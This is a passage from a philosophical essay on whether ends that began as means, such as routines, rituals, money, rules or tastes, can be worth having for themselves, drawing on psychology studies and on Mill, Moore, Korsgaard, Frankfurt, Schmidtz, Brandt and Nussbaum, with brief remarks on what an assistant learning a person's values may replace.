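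In February 2014, a strike closed some London Underground stations and forced commuters to find other routes. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow these commuters and found that about one in twenty never went back to their old route. Those commuters had repeated the same journey every working day but dropped it as soon as they found a better one, which is how people treat a means. The rest may have gone back because their old route was the fastest, so their return doesn't show that they were fond of it.

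Sometimes a much smaller obstacle is enough to weaken a habit. In an experiment that De Wit and colleagues describe, Neal, Wood and colleagues gave people stale popcorn (*The Pull of the Past*, 2011). Those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat more of it in a cinema, but not in a meeting room. The habit also had much less effect when people had to eat with their other hand. Switching hands should matter little to someone who is eating the popcorn because they want it.

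Giving up money to keep a routine is harder to explain as habit. In *Exercise Deprivation*, Baekeland (1970) wanted to pay people who exercised regularly to stop for a month. Many of those who exercised almost every day said they would not stop for any amount of money, so Baekeland had to recruit people who exercised less often. Even they slept worse and felt more anxious during the month. The people who refused clearly wanted something more than the money. But they may have wanted to stay fit or keep their spirits up, in which case exercise was still a means, and some may have felt unable to stop. Offering them another activity that did as much for their health and mood would have better tested whether they valued exercise itself.

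*Man Versus Machine* (Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni, 2018) comes closer to that comparison. It reports six studies of automated products for activities such as cooking, fishing and cycling. People who identified with an activity resisted automation when it made the result less their own doing. Someone who bakes only to have bread should welcome a machine that bakes it well, so this resistance is strong evidence that the result wasn't their only goal. It is also strong evidence against habit as the explanation. But it suggests that these people valued having made the thing themselves, and a baker like that might give up kneading for another method if the bread still felt like her own work.

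On reflection, people often don't endorse what they repeat. De Wit and colleagues note that, in diary studies, intentions only weakly predict behaviour that people have repeated many times. Someone who says every week that she means to stop watching the late news, but watches it anyway, has a routine she doesn't endorse. By contrast, someone who forgets her routine in a busy week and then deliberately resumes it endorses hers. From a record of their behaviour alone, the first person would seem to value her routine more.

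People sometimes find routine itself worthwhile. In *Routines and Meaning in Life* (2019), Heintzelman and King report that people felt their lives were more meaningful when they were doing what they usually did at that time of day. So Alice might value having a Sunday routine more than she values soup. If so, the assistant could replace the soup with bread, but it shouldn't fill each Sunday with something new.

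### Copying steps that do nothing

Rituals make the problem harder, because experimenters often can't tell which result to remove. A ritual is a fixed sequence of actions, at least some of which have no obvious practical effect. To devalue the result of walking three times around an altar, an experimenter would first need to know what the walkers believe the result is.

Psychologists have studied how people pick up such steps by showing children how to open puzzle boxes. In *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) demonstrated a method that included poking a stick into a hole at the top, which did nothing to release the reward. When the box was transparent and the poking was visibly useless, chimpanzees mostly skipped it. Children aged three and four still copied it, which researchers call over-imitation.

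Perhaps the children thought that the useless step did something, as Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) argue in *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation*. They first praised children for pointing out which of an adult's actions were unnecessary. The children still copied useless steps on new objects, even after being told to do only what was necessary. Lyons and colleagues conclude that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causes of the result. If that is right, the child mistakes the extra step for a means to the result, and copying it is not evidence about acquired ends.

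Kenward (2012) found that young children often object when a puppet leaves out an unnecessary action, which this account does not predict. In *Over-Imitating Preschoolers Believe Unnecessary Actions Are Normative and Enforce Their Performance by a Third Party*, 48 children aged three and five watched an adult do a task that included an unnecessary action. A puppet then did the task without that action. Most of the children protested, and some told the puppet what it should have done. They protested even when the puppet had already reached the goal, so they can't have been worried that it would fail.

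How an adult presents the task also matters. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why Do Children Overimitate?*, sometimes introduced the actions as a way of reaching a goal and sometimes as an activity with a name. Children who heard the name copied the useless step more often and objected more when a puppet omitted it. This makes sense if they thought the step was part of the activity, much as bouncing the ball is part of basketball even though carrying it would be faster.

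These children had learned a rule within minutes, but that doesn't show they valued the extra step as an end. A child can insist on the rules of a game that bores her, or correct a puppet because she expects the adult to approve. To find out whether she wants the step for itself, experimenters would have to leave her alone with the box and see whether she still performs it. They could also let her choose between that box and one that gives the same prize without the extra step. Many children might pick the quicker box and still scold a puppet for skipping the step on the slower one.

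### Anger at small changes

Adults can be just as strict. In *When Alterations Are Violations*, Stein, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) ran seven studies with 4,213 people on how people respond when someone changes a group's ritual. In one, Jewish participants read about changes to the Passover ritual, and minor changes made them about as angry as major ones. If they had cared only about some result of the ritual, we would expect more anger at changes that threatened that result more.

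In another of the studies, Stein and colleagues asked Jewish and Muslim participants about a proposal to alter circumcision to make it safer. The Jewish participants saw circumcision as more of a ritual than the Muslim participants did, and were angrier about the proposal. Anyone who regards circumcision purely as a medical or hygienic measure should welcome a safer procedure. Comparing two religious groups is a rough test, because they differ in many other ways, but it does measure how people react to a better way of getting the same result, which few studies of routines do.

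People might also be angry because they suspect that someone who changes a ritual has little respect for the group. Stein and colleagues found that anger at changes to the Pledge of Allegiance, which many American schoolchildren recite, depended partly on the intentions of the person who made the changes. They also found that the more people thought a ritual symbolised the group's sacred values, the more they protected it. On this reading, people want loyalty to the group or its values for its own sake, and the ritual matters because it expresses that loyalty.

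### Belonging, signalling and calm

Some rituals are means to an end even for the people who perform them. Many Brazilians use *simpatias*, short recipes of ritual acts for problems such as asthma, smoking or bad luck. In *Evaluating Ritual Efficacy*, Legare and Souza (2012) asked people to judge invented *simpatias*. The participants expected better results from the ones with more steps and more repetition. A person who follows such a recipe to quit smoking has no reason to continue it once she has quit.

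Rituals can also serve goals that people are less ready to name. In *Priming Third-Party Ostracism Increases Affiliative Imitation in Children*, Over and Carpenter (2009) found that five-year-olds who had watched a cartoon in which a group of shapes shut out another shape copied an adult's actions more closely than children who had watched a neutral cartoon. They seem to have imitated the adult to get on good terms with them, which would make the copying a means to belonging.

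A ritual that requires people to give up time, money or comfort can also show others that they are committed, since someone with no loyalty to the group would not bother. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Sosis and Bressler examined the records of 83 American communes, mostly from the nineteenth century. Religious communes that demanded more of their members, such as giving up certain foods or contact with outsiders, lasted longer. Secular communes showed no such pattern. This is evidence about what such demands do for a group, but it doesn't show why any member complied. A ritual can hold a commune together even if nobody performs it for that purpose, just as people can eat because they are hungry without thinking about survival.

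People can feel for themselves when a ritual calms them. Lang, Krátký and Xygalatas (2020), in *The Role of Ritual Behaviour in Anxiety Reduction*, made Hindu women in Mauritius anxious, then had some perform their usual prayers in a temple while others sat and rested. Those who prayed reported less anxiety afterwards, and their heartbeats also indicated that they were calmer. Some of them may pray partly to become calm. One could test this by offering them something just as calming, such as a walk by the sea. If they took the walk and stopped praying, calm was their goal.

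Few believers would accept that exchange, but they could refuse it without valuing prayer as an end. A ritual may be part of what a person wants, just as not shouting at a drunk is part of being tolerant. A woman might light candles every Friday evening because she wants to live as her grandparents did. She would refuse any substitute that they wouldn't have recognised, but she might stop if she learned that they had never lit candles.

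Even if rituals are really about belonging, they may not be replaceable. If saying a congregation's prayers is part of belonging to it, an assistant that found the worshipper equally friendly company elsewhere would be giving her something different. When a learner decides what it may safely replace, whether the prayer has a substitute matters more than whether it is strictly an end. The simplest way to find out whether a substitute would do is to offer it and let the worshipper decline.

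### When the rule replaces its purpose

The sociologist Robert Merton thought whole organisations could turn means into ends. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), he describes officials who learn rules as a way of serving the public and come to follow them for their own sake. Merton called this the displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

In Merton's explanation, an organisation works well only if officials apply its rules reliably, so it trains them to feel strongly about the rules. As a safety margin, it encourages more devotion than the work requires. Officials then come to see the rules as absolute and stop connecting them with their purposes. This usually does no harm, but when a case arises that the rule-makers never imagined, the same devotion that makes officials reliable stops them from adapting.

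His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone as a member of an American expedition, on a ship flying the American flag. If the rule was meant to ensure that new citizens had a settled connection with the country, the decision seems to defeat the rule's purpose.

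However, the case does not show that anyone had come to value the rule for its own sake. The naturalisation bureau may have had a good reason for its decision: it explained that it could not treat the expedition's base as American soil without meddling in international questions beyond its authority. Merton also points out that officials can expect regular promotion and a pension if they stay out of trouble, which gives them a selfish motive for following rules to the letter. An official who refuses an exception to protect her pension is still treating the rule as a means.

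To tell whether an official has made the rule an end, one would have to see what she does when nobody will check her decision and bending the rule would help her career. If she still refuses, someone could ask her why. She might say that officials who make exceptions for famous pilots soon make them for their friends, in which case she follows the rule for the sake of fairness. If she instead agrees that the rule protects nobody in this case but still insists on it, that suggests she has made it an end.

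## Can an end that began as a means be worth having for its own sake?

Merton thought something had gone wrong with an official who insists on a rule even when it protects nobody. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), praises a similar state of mind. He held that actions are virtuous only because they tend to promote happiness, which makes virtue a means. But he also held that a person's mind is not in the right state unless she loves virtue for itself, even on an occasion when it brings none of its usual benefits.

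### How money becomes part of happiness

Mill was trying to prove that happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. He thought the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Everyone desires happiness, so happiness is desirable as an end. To show that nothing else is, Mill had to show that people never want anything else for its own sake. But people obviously do want other things for their own sake, including virtue, money, power and fame.

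Mill answered that something first wanted as a means can become part of happiness. Money starts out no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it for what it buys. Through long association, some come to want it for itself, and their desire to own it may keep growing while their desire for the things it buys fades. Such a person is happy to have money and unhappy to be without it. Mill thought happiness is made up of parts, such as music and health, and for that person money has become one of them.

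The evidence that people really come to love money in this way is thin, but suppose that some do. Mill thought people are lucky to be able to change like this, because life would offer little happiness if they could enjoy only the pleasures they were born with. He also thought acquired pleasures last longer and fill more of a life.

Mill did not welcome all acquired ends equally, though. He thought that people who love money, power or fame often harm those around them, while nothing makes a person more of a blessing to others than a love of virtue. He concluded that a utilitarian should tolerate the love of money until it does more harm than good, and encourage the love of virtue as far as possible.

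Mill argues for firm virtue partly on the grounds that people need to be able to rely on one another. Suppose a woman makes 100 promises. Keeping 95 of them does 10 units of good each, keeping the other 5 does 2 units of harm each, and breaking a promise does no good or harm. If she keeps them all, she does 950 − 10 = 940 units of good. If she decides each case on its merits and never makes a mistake, she does 950. But wrongly breaking a single promise loses 10 units, which wipes out her advantage, and most people who judge their own cases will make more than one mistake in a hundred.

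Mill distinguishes loving virtue from practising it out of habit, and gives reliability as a reason for making it a habit. Someone of settled character may keep doing right after the pleasure has gone, because she has always done so. Mill calls this firmness a means to good, not good in itself, and adds that the result of habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". On this view, morning scales become a new part of a violinist's happiness if she loves them, but not if she plays them only out of habit.

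Mill has more trouble with a contented miser who harms nobody. The hoard is part of this man's happiness, just as music is part of a musician's. Mill can say, perhaps rightly, that the miser would be happier if he loved other things, but he can't say that the miser is wrong to love money for itself.

### Moore's objection

In "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore ridicules Mill's claim that money can become part of happiness. Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and Moore objects that coins cannot be part of it because they are not feelings. He says one might as well call a cab-horse indistinguishable from St Paul's Cathedral. Moore also argues that if a miser wants the coins themselves, he wants something other than happiness, and Mill's proof fails. He accuses Mill of hiding this problem by treating a means to an end as if it were part of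 that end. Mill's hedonism depends on that distinction, because it holds that anything other than pleasure can be good only as a means.

Mill could reply that the pleasure of owning the coins is part of happiness, not the coins themselves. *Utilitarianism* partly supports this reading, since it says that people who want virtue for itself do so because they take pleasure in being aware of it or are pained by its absence. But if the miser wants the pleasure, the coins are still a means, only a more direct one than when he used to spend them. If he wants the coins themselves, he wants something that is not a pleasure.

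Mill would probably have rejected the choice between wanting money for itself and wanting it for pleasure. *Utilitarianism* treats wanting a thing for itself and finding the idea of it pleasant as two names for one psychological fact. On this view, the miser does want the coins, and wanting them consists in finding the thought of them pleasant. Pleasure would then be the way he wants them, not something further he hopes to get from them.

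This reply avoids Moore's dilemma, but it depends on a doubtful psychological claim. An advanced addict may want a drug intensely while getting little pleasure from it, and Allport's workman may want to finish the back of a drawer properly without enjoying the job. Mill could insist that both must find the idea of what they want pleasant, simply because they want it. But that would make the claim true by definition, so observing what people want could no longer support it, even though Mill says the question is one of fact and experience.

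### Two distinctions in goodness

Korsgaard (1983) offers Mill a better solution in *Two distinctions in goodness*, arguing that philosophers often confuse two distinctions. One is between things people value as ends and things they value as means. The other is between things that have value in themselves and things that get their value from something else. Langton (2007) explains that the first is about how we value things and the second is about how things have value.

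The way a person values a thing can differ from where its value comes from. Someone may own a beautiful painting and value it only because it hides a damp patch. If beauty is valuable in itself, the painting has value in itself even though its owner values it only as a means. A widower may treasure his wife's reading glasses, though he has no use for them and they would be worth nothing to him if they had belonged to a stranger. He values them as an end, but their value comes from their connection with her.

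Confusing the two distinctions leads people to think that anything good only because it is pleasant must be a mere means to pleasure. A woman who loves string quartets wants the music itself, though her enjoyment is a condition of its being good for her. Perhaps quartets would not be worth playing if nobody enjoyed them, but that doesn't mean she uses them to produce a pleasant feeling and would happily take a pill that had the same effect.

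Mill can say the same about virtue and money. They are ends for people who love them, and they are good for those people only if those people take pleasure in them. If so, Moore was wrong to say that Mill had erased the line between means and ends. The miser's coins were a means while he wanted them for what they would buy, and they became an end when he began to want them regardless of what they would buy.

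Moore was right, however, that on this account Mill can no longer hold that pleasure is the only thing desirable as an end, because music, virtue and perhaps money are desirable as ends too. This is a large concession for a hedonist, but it doesn't matter if we only want to know whether Alice's vegetables can be worth having for themselves.

The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) adds a distinction that helps explain "part of happiness". Something can have value for its own sake without being our ultimate concern, because it may contribute value to something larger. For example, Alice wants vegetables for their own sake, while her friends, who may not care about vegetables at all, want her to have them because they care about her. Korsgaard has since defended a more general claim along these lines in *Natural History of the Good* (2025), that everything good must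 be good for someone.

None of this resolves Moore's other complaint against Mill, that *Utilitarianism* confuses what people desire with what is desirable. "Audible" means "able to be heard", but "desirable" in Mill's argument has to mean "worth desiring", and people desire plenty of things that aren't worth desiring. Korsgaard's distinctions leave room for acquired ends that are worth having, but they don't help us identify which ones are.

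### Lincoln's pen

Moore tested whether something is good in itself by imagining that it exists completely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. A heap of coins in an otherwise empty universe would be worth nothing, and so would the widower's glasses or a prayer that someone says because her grandparents said it. If only things that pass Moore's test can be worth having for their own sake, many acquired ends are worthless except as means.

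*Rethinking intrinsic value* (Kagan, 1998) argues against this restriction. Kagan's best-known example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Nobody needs the pen now, but Kagan suggests that people could reasonably value it for its own sake, and that the world would be poorer if someone destroyed it. Most or all of this value comes from what the pen was used to do. So a thing may be valuable for its own sake because it was a good means.

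Korsgaard thinks that people value some things for their own sake on the condition that those things are useful. Her example is a mink coat. People who want one would not exchange it for a plastic parka, even if the parka kept them warmer. Refusing the warmer option is a sign that they want the coat as an end, but nobody would have wanted coats if people did not feel the cold.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, agree with Korsgaard that a thing's relations can make it valuable for its own sake, but they think part of her argument is confused. She says that the source of a thing's value may lie outside it, in someone's desire. They reply that "source" can mean two things. In chess, a move is legal because of where the pieces stand, but the conventions of the game make such moves legal. Likewise, Alice's preference may make vegetables good for her, but the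 features she prefers them for, such as taste and crunch, belong to the vegetables.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen rely instead on examples such as a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. One could object that an admirer values the dress only as a means of feeling connected to Diana. They answer that the wish for a connection may explain how she came to value the dress without being what she now values it for. Alice's case requires the same distinction. Her health explains how she came to want vegetables, but it need not be what she wants them for today.

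The view that relations can give a thing this kind of value has become popular, but Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that the famous examples fail by their own defenders' standards. Tucker considers three of the defenders' accounts of value for its own sake. On the first, a thing has such value only if its value does not derive from the value of something else. But the pen is supposed to be valuable because it was useful, and it was useful because emancipation was good, so its value derives from the value of emancipation. On the second, it must be fitting to care about the thing for its own sake, and on the third, the thing must add directly to the value of the world. Tucker argues that these two accounts exclude the pen for much the same reason, and concludes that it has sentimental value, which is different from value for its own sake.

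A defender could say that the pen's value depends only partly on emancipation. Tucker replies that, by this standard, almost everything would be worth having for its own sake. A knife's value as a tool depends partly on its shape and not only on the value of what it cuts, yet the knife is plainly a means.

Tucker's argument seems sound for the pen. If Lincoln had used it only to sign a laundry receipt, few people would want to preserve it. But most acquired ends differ from the pen, which Kagan claims is valuable now because of its history. Alice's history only caused her to start liking vegetables, and they would be worth just as much to her if she had liked them from birth. Tucker's argument therefore applies only to acquired ends that people value for their history, such as a family's old recipe. Even then it changes little in practice, because replacing the widower's glasses with an identical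 pair would wrong him equally whether we call the original pair's value final or sentimental.

### Why people need new ends

Several philosophers argue that people need ends they did not start with, which is a stronger claim than that such ends can be worth having.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, imagines a person who wants everything only for the sake of something else. She would be busy but would never reach a final goal, so she could never feel that she had achieved anything. Hannah Arendt, quoted in Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, makes a similar point about a society that values only usefulness: "utility established as meaning generates meaninglessness".

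For Frankfurt, a person who wants something for itself cares about it only if she also wants to go on wanting it, and would see it as a lapse on her part if the desire faded. In an idle moment she may want to flick away a crumb, but she doesn't care about doing so if she wouldn't mind losing the desire. By this standard, someone who would be glad to lose her taste for the late news doesn't care about it, however regularly she watches.

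Frankfurt thinks that our final ends come from love, which need not be a response to any merit in what we love. Children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that love does not usually come from noticing the children's value. If this is right, Allport's reluctant mother could come to love her child without discovering anything new about him. When she did, he became important to her, and his good gave her new reasons.

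In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), Frankfurt argues that ends are also useful to have. He imagines someone who can do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. He thinks a life spent pressing the button would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that required complex and varied work. So a person has reason to adopt a demanding end partly for the sake of the activity it makes possible.

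*The Paradox of the End*, an essay by Iddo Landau, presents an extreme version of this idea. Once we reach a goal, we lose the striving that made life meaningful, so the goal's real value is that it directs our efforts. The goal is then a means to the striving, which is the real end. This fits some hobbies but not medicine. A surgeon may love operating, but if she were disappointed whenever a patient recovered without surgery, we would think she had forgotten what surgery is for.

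### Choosing an end for a reason

*Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) argues that we can have reasons for choosing a final end even though we pursue it for no further reason, because the reasons for choosing an end can differ from the reasons for pursuing it. For example, Schmidtz may have cultivated a love of writing because people who love to write do well in universities. That doesn't mean Schmidtz now writes only to advance a career, or would stop after retiring.

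The main example is Kate, a teenager who wants to settle on a career but doesn't know what to do with her life. She decides to become a surgeon and in time comes to value surgery for itself. Schmidtz calls her original goal a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by giving birth to other ends. Once Kate has settled on surgery, she no longer has the goal of settling on a career, so she can't be pursuing surgery as a means to it. If she had gone into medicine only for prestige, she would lose her reason to continue once she stopped wanting prestige.

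Schmidtz mentions in passing that a person might be healthier if she ate broccoli for its taste than for her health. Alice may therefore have had a good reason to let eating vegetables become an end, since people who enjoy vegetables are more likely to keep eating them. A supplement would remove that reason for acquiring the taste, but she would still have the taste and get pleasure from it.

Schmidtz suggests that people have reason to want ends because they begin with a bare instinct to survive, which weakens if they find nothing to live for. Once they acquire other ends, survival becomes worthwhile partly as a means of pursuing them. These reasons are circular, but each step is a claim about human psychology that could turn out to be false. Schmidtz compares the starting point to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than a foundation, which has to keep supporting the building.

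One weakness of this account is that nearly any absorbing pursuit, including a cruel one, would give Kate something to live for. Schmidtz offers ways to compare ends, such as whether they suit a person's talents, challenge her enough and leave her able to care about other things. A drug habit does badly by these standards because it damages her capacity to pursue anything else. A chess grandmaster is harder to judge. He may be perfectly satisfied because chess has weakened his ability to enjoy anything else, in which case he has less to live for than he might have had. But these standards measure what an end does for the person who has it, and they don't settle whether the end is worthy in some further sense.

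### Ends that keep moving

John Dewey doubted that we should sort things into means and ends once and for all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), he thought the solution to one problem becomes the source of another, so an end in one context is a means in the next. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he observes that people set up targets to give their shooting a point, rather than shooting because there happen to be targets.

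Dewey also thought we can't judge an end without looking at what it takes to reach it. *Theory of Valuation* (1939) borrows a comic story by Charles Lamb, in which villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then keep burning down houses to get more. The pork is still delicious, but it is absurd to want it when getting it means burning down a house. An acquired end can become absurd in the same way if pursuing it comes to require greater sacrifices and the person never reconsiders it.

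Monroe Beardsley took the pragmatist theme further and argued that nothing has value except through its relations to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that even if everything valuable is also useful for something else, it may still be valuable for its own sake. For example, Alice can enjoy her soup on Sunday for its own sake and also value it because it leaves her leftovers for Monday.

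In *Gradation, Integration, and Mutation*, a chapter on how to rank values, Ralph Barton Perry saw no reason to think that ends as such are superior to means, since almost any interest can play either role. People eat to live and live to eat, and they play games for fun or for money. Admirers of art and learning say that people ought to pursue them as ends because they are higher, so it would be circular to rank them higher because people pursue them as ends. When the miser began to want money for itself, what he would lose without it changed, but the money did not become more valuable.

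Games show how easily people can adopt an end and then drop it. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes players who want to win, either for its own sake or for a prize, from players who want to win only so that they can enjoy the struggle. Nguyen calls the second kind "striving play". Striving players reverse the usual relation between means and ends, because they adopt the end of winning for the sake of the struggle.

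The party game Twister helps to show that striving play exists. Players put their hands and feet on coloured spots until somebody falls over, which is what makes it fun. But falling is funny only if the players are really trying to stay up. So they have to want to win while they play, although winning isn't why they are playing. If someone offered to declare them winners before the game, they would have no reason to accept.

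A striving player has a reason outside the game for adopting the goal, but she pursues it wholeheartedly while the game lasts. This supports Schmidtz's claim that reasons for choosing an end can differ from reasons for pursuing it. Striving play is a less complete model of the ends that people acquire over years. The player stops caring about the score at the end of the evening, but the musician cannot choose to stop loving the violin, and would not want to. Frankfurt would say that the musician cares about music, while the player cares about the struggle and adopts the goal of winning only temporarily.

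### Does a humble origin count against an end?

People often try to discredit an end by pointing out where it came from. Suppose a man started going to the opera to impress his employer, and thirty years later, long after retiring, he still goes twice a month. His sister says, "You only like opera because you wanted a promotion." She may be right about how it began, but that counts against opera only if its value to him still depends on the promotion.

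A humble origin also can't discredit an end by itself, because every end has one. Schmidtz suggests that animals have an instinct to survive because those without it left fewer descendants. Love of one's children presumably has a similar history. If such a history made an end worthless, the ends we are born with would be as worthless as the ones we acquire. Frankfurt adds that a person may want exactly what she wants to want even if chance or causes outside her control made her that way.

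A better criticism is that the person still acts on the old reason, and that the reason is mistaken. If Alice keeps eating vegetables because she wrongly believes they prevent a certain illness, she still wants them as a means, and she should stop wanting them for that reason once she learns the truth. This criticism depends on what she believes today, so her critic has to find that out.

The man's sister might argue instead that his history would have made him love opera whether or not it was any good. Rats will work for a light that once came before food, and they would have worked just as hard for a different light if that one had come before food. If people acquire ends in the same way, the strength of a person's attachment to something is little evidence of its merits, so a miser's love of gold doesn't show that gold is worth having.

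How much this matters depends on what makes an end good, which philosophers disagree about. Moore thought things are good whether or not anyone wants them. Korsgaard, in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, calls this objectivism and contrasts it with subjectivism, which explains good ends by a psychological state, such as pleasure or desire. For an objectivist, if the man learns that he would have loved opera whether or not it was good, he should be less confident that it is good, although it may still be. Frankfurt thinks things are important to us only because we care about them or about something they affect. On that view, the man's love was never evidence of independent merit, so explaining where it came from doesn't make opera less important to him.

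Even on Frankfurt's view, an end can be criticized, because a person usually cares about many things and pursuing one may damage the others. Some ways of acquiring an end also seem worse than others. Richard Brandt proposed testing desires against full information, and other philosophers worry about people who have learned to want only what a harsh life allows them. A critic who appeals to an end's history has to show what is wrong with that history, not just that the end began as a means.

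A critic could complain that Allport's miser may sit in a cold house, refuse to help a sick friend and be no happier for the money he saves. But those complaints would be just as strong if he had been born loving money.

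## When is an acquired end a mistake?

Philosophers have proposed several tests for wants that have gone wrong, and four examples can show how well the tests work. Three come from Allport: the miser, the reluctant mother who came to love her child, and a musician who mastered his instrument because a rebuke had stung him. Nobody taunts the musician now, but he loves the instrument "more than anything else in the world". The fourth is a woman who washes her hands compulsively.

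Most people would say that nothing is wrong with what the musician and the mother want, and that something is wrong in the hand-washer's case. They would disagree with each other about the miser. A good test should explain these judgements or give us a reason to change them.

### Would the want survive the facts?

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is irrational if it would disappear once the person thought hard enough about the facts. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person works without a therapist and repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Nobody may praise, reward or relax her, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to change her desires. A desire that would survive the process counts as rational,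 and Brandt meant this test to apply to ends as well as means.

Brandt described four kinds of mistaken desire, which Piper sets out in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Some desires rest on false beliefs. For example, a son may want to be a stockbroker because he thinks his parents care most about his financial security, when they would rather he were happy. Others, such as a distaste for a low-status job that is satisfying in practice, come from advertising or prejudice instead of experience. A person may also generalise from an unusual case, as when one bite makes her afraid of all dogs. Finally, severe childhood deprivation may produce a desire, such as a drive for wealth in someone who grew up poor.

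The son wants to be a stockbroker only as a means, so learning the truth removes his reason for wanting it. The miser is a harder case because, if poverty gave him his love of money, he may know that he is no longer poor and still love it.

Brandt thought reflection could weaken such a desire by undoing the conditioning behind it. In one of Piper's examples, a baby associates condensed milk with being cared for, and as an adult craves it so much that she neglects her friends, who could actually comfort her. She may weaken the craving by reminding herself that milk and care are different things.

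But people could perhaps weaken almost anything they have learned to like in this way. Brandt saw the problem, and gave as examples "A liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother". He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that reflection would actually reduce it. Piper objects that this restriction achieves nothing, because what "would actually" happen is still imaginary. That seems too harsh, since we can sensibly say that a cup would break if dropped. The practical difficulty is that nobody has put the miser through Brandt's procedure. Piper doubts it would work on people like him, because thinking about a poor childhood may make a man prouder of his wealth and keener to have more.

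*Irrational Desires* (Hubin, 1991) argues that even if thinking about the facts did remove a desire, this would not show that the desire was a mistake. The question is whether the desire should survive the facts, not whether it would. A man may want to spend his life with a woman, though he would change his mind if he knew every thought she had ever had. He will never know those thoughts, so it is hard to see why they should count against living with her. A diner may lose her appetite for tripe by dwelling on where it comes from, but perhaps only because she is squeamish. Thinking about the facts might even set off a chemical reaction in her brain that stopped her wanting anything.

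The mother could lose her devotion for equally poor reasons. In Allport's description, her son may turn out to be a criminal who drains her money and strength. If she pictured this vividly, night after night, she might stop caring about him. But she might stop only because she was exhausted, which would not mean she had been wrong to love him.

Parfit (2001) gives a more general version of the objection in *Rationality and Reasons*. What a person would want after informed deliberation is a fact about her psychology. On Parfit's view, her reasons for wanting something come from what makes it worth having, and no fact about her psychology can replace them.

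Some desires that seem plainly mistaken also pass Brandt's test. He accepted that some desires, learned firmly at an early age, may resist any amount of reflection, and that these count as rational. Sennett points out that the same would be true of the desires of a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger, or an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. Allport mentions the writer W. E. Leonard, who traced an intense phobia to a fright from a locomotive early in life but remained afraid.

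The hand-washer may likewise know that her hands are clean and still feel that she has to wash them. In a standard treatment, patients touch something that feels contaminated to them and then don't wash, which goes well beyond reflecting on information. If reflection alone can't remove her urge, the urge is rational by Brandt's definition.

Brandt gave two reasons to care about the test. People prefer desires that would survive learning the facts, and irrational desires tend to leave them worse off. Hubin replies that both reasons depend on what the person already wants. Still, it is worth asking why a want fades under reflection. It may have rested on a false belief, which is a good reason to give it up, or it may have faded because of squeamishness, which is not a good reason.

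### Did a lack of options shape it?

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox cannot reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green. Elster, in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them. Elster calls such preferences, which people adjust to what is possible, "adaptive preferences".

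In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes women in India whose expectations had adapted in this way. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She did not protest, because she took it for granted that nothing would change. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, severely malnourished women with no reliable source of clean water did not consider their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme raised their awareness, they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

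Nussbaum argues that habit, fear, low expectations and injustice can deform what people want, so existing wants are a poor basis for deciding people's basic rights. But she also rejects giving no weight to what people want. It matters to her that the women in Andhra Pradesh are happy with the changes and wouldn't choose to go back.

These women had accepted dirty water but had not come to want it for its own sake. Allport's "prisoner who comes to love his shackles" is a closer example of an acquired end. Many people would say that the prisoner's love is a mistake, and that his imprisonment explains why.

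Almost everything people want depends partly on what was available to them. A girl who grows up in a village with a fiddle but no piano may fall in love with the fiddle. She might have loved the piano more, but that doesn't make her love of the fiddle defective.

Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal separates those worth pursuing from those that are not. If the girl thinks about her love of the fiddle and stands by it, she has made no mistake. *Colburn on Covert Influences* (Bruckner 2011) is a later reply to Ben Colburn, who holds that preferences are defective if they arise through covert influences. Bruckner denies that Colburn has shown anything wrong with them, but adds that a person should consider how she came to have a preference as well as what it is a preference for. In one case from this debate, someone learns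 the real cause of her liking for ice cream and still likes it. Bruckner notes that what causes a preference may differ from what sustains it, as with Alice and her vegetables.

This defence seems right about the fiddle, but it gives Jayamma's employer too easy an excuse. He could say that she has thought about her wages and accepts them. The best reply is that the wages are unfair whatever she thinks of them and however she came to think it. Her history matters mainly because it gives us a reason to find out what she would want if she could have more.

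### Has a number taken over?

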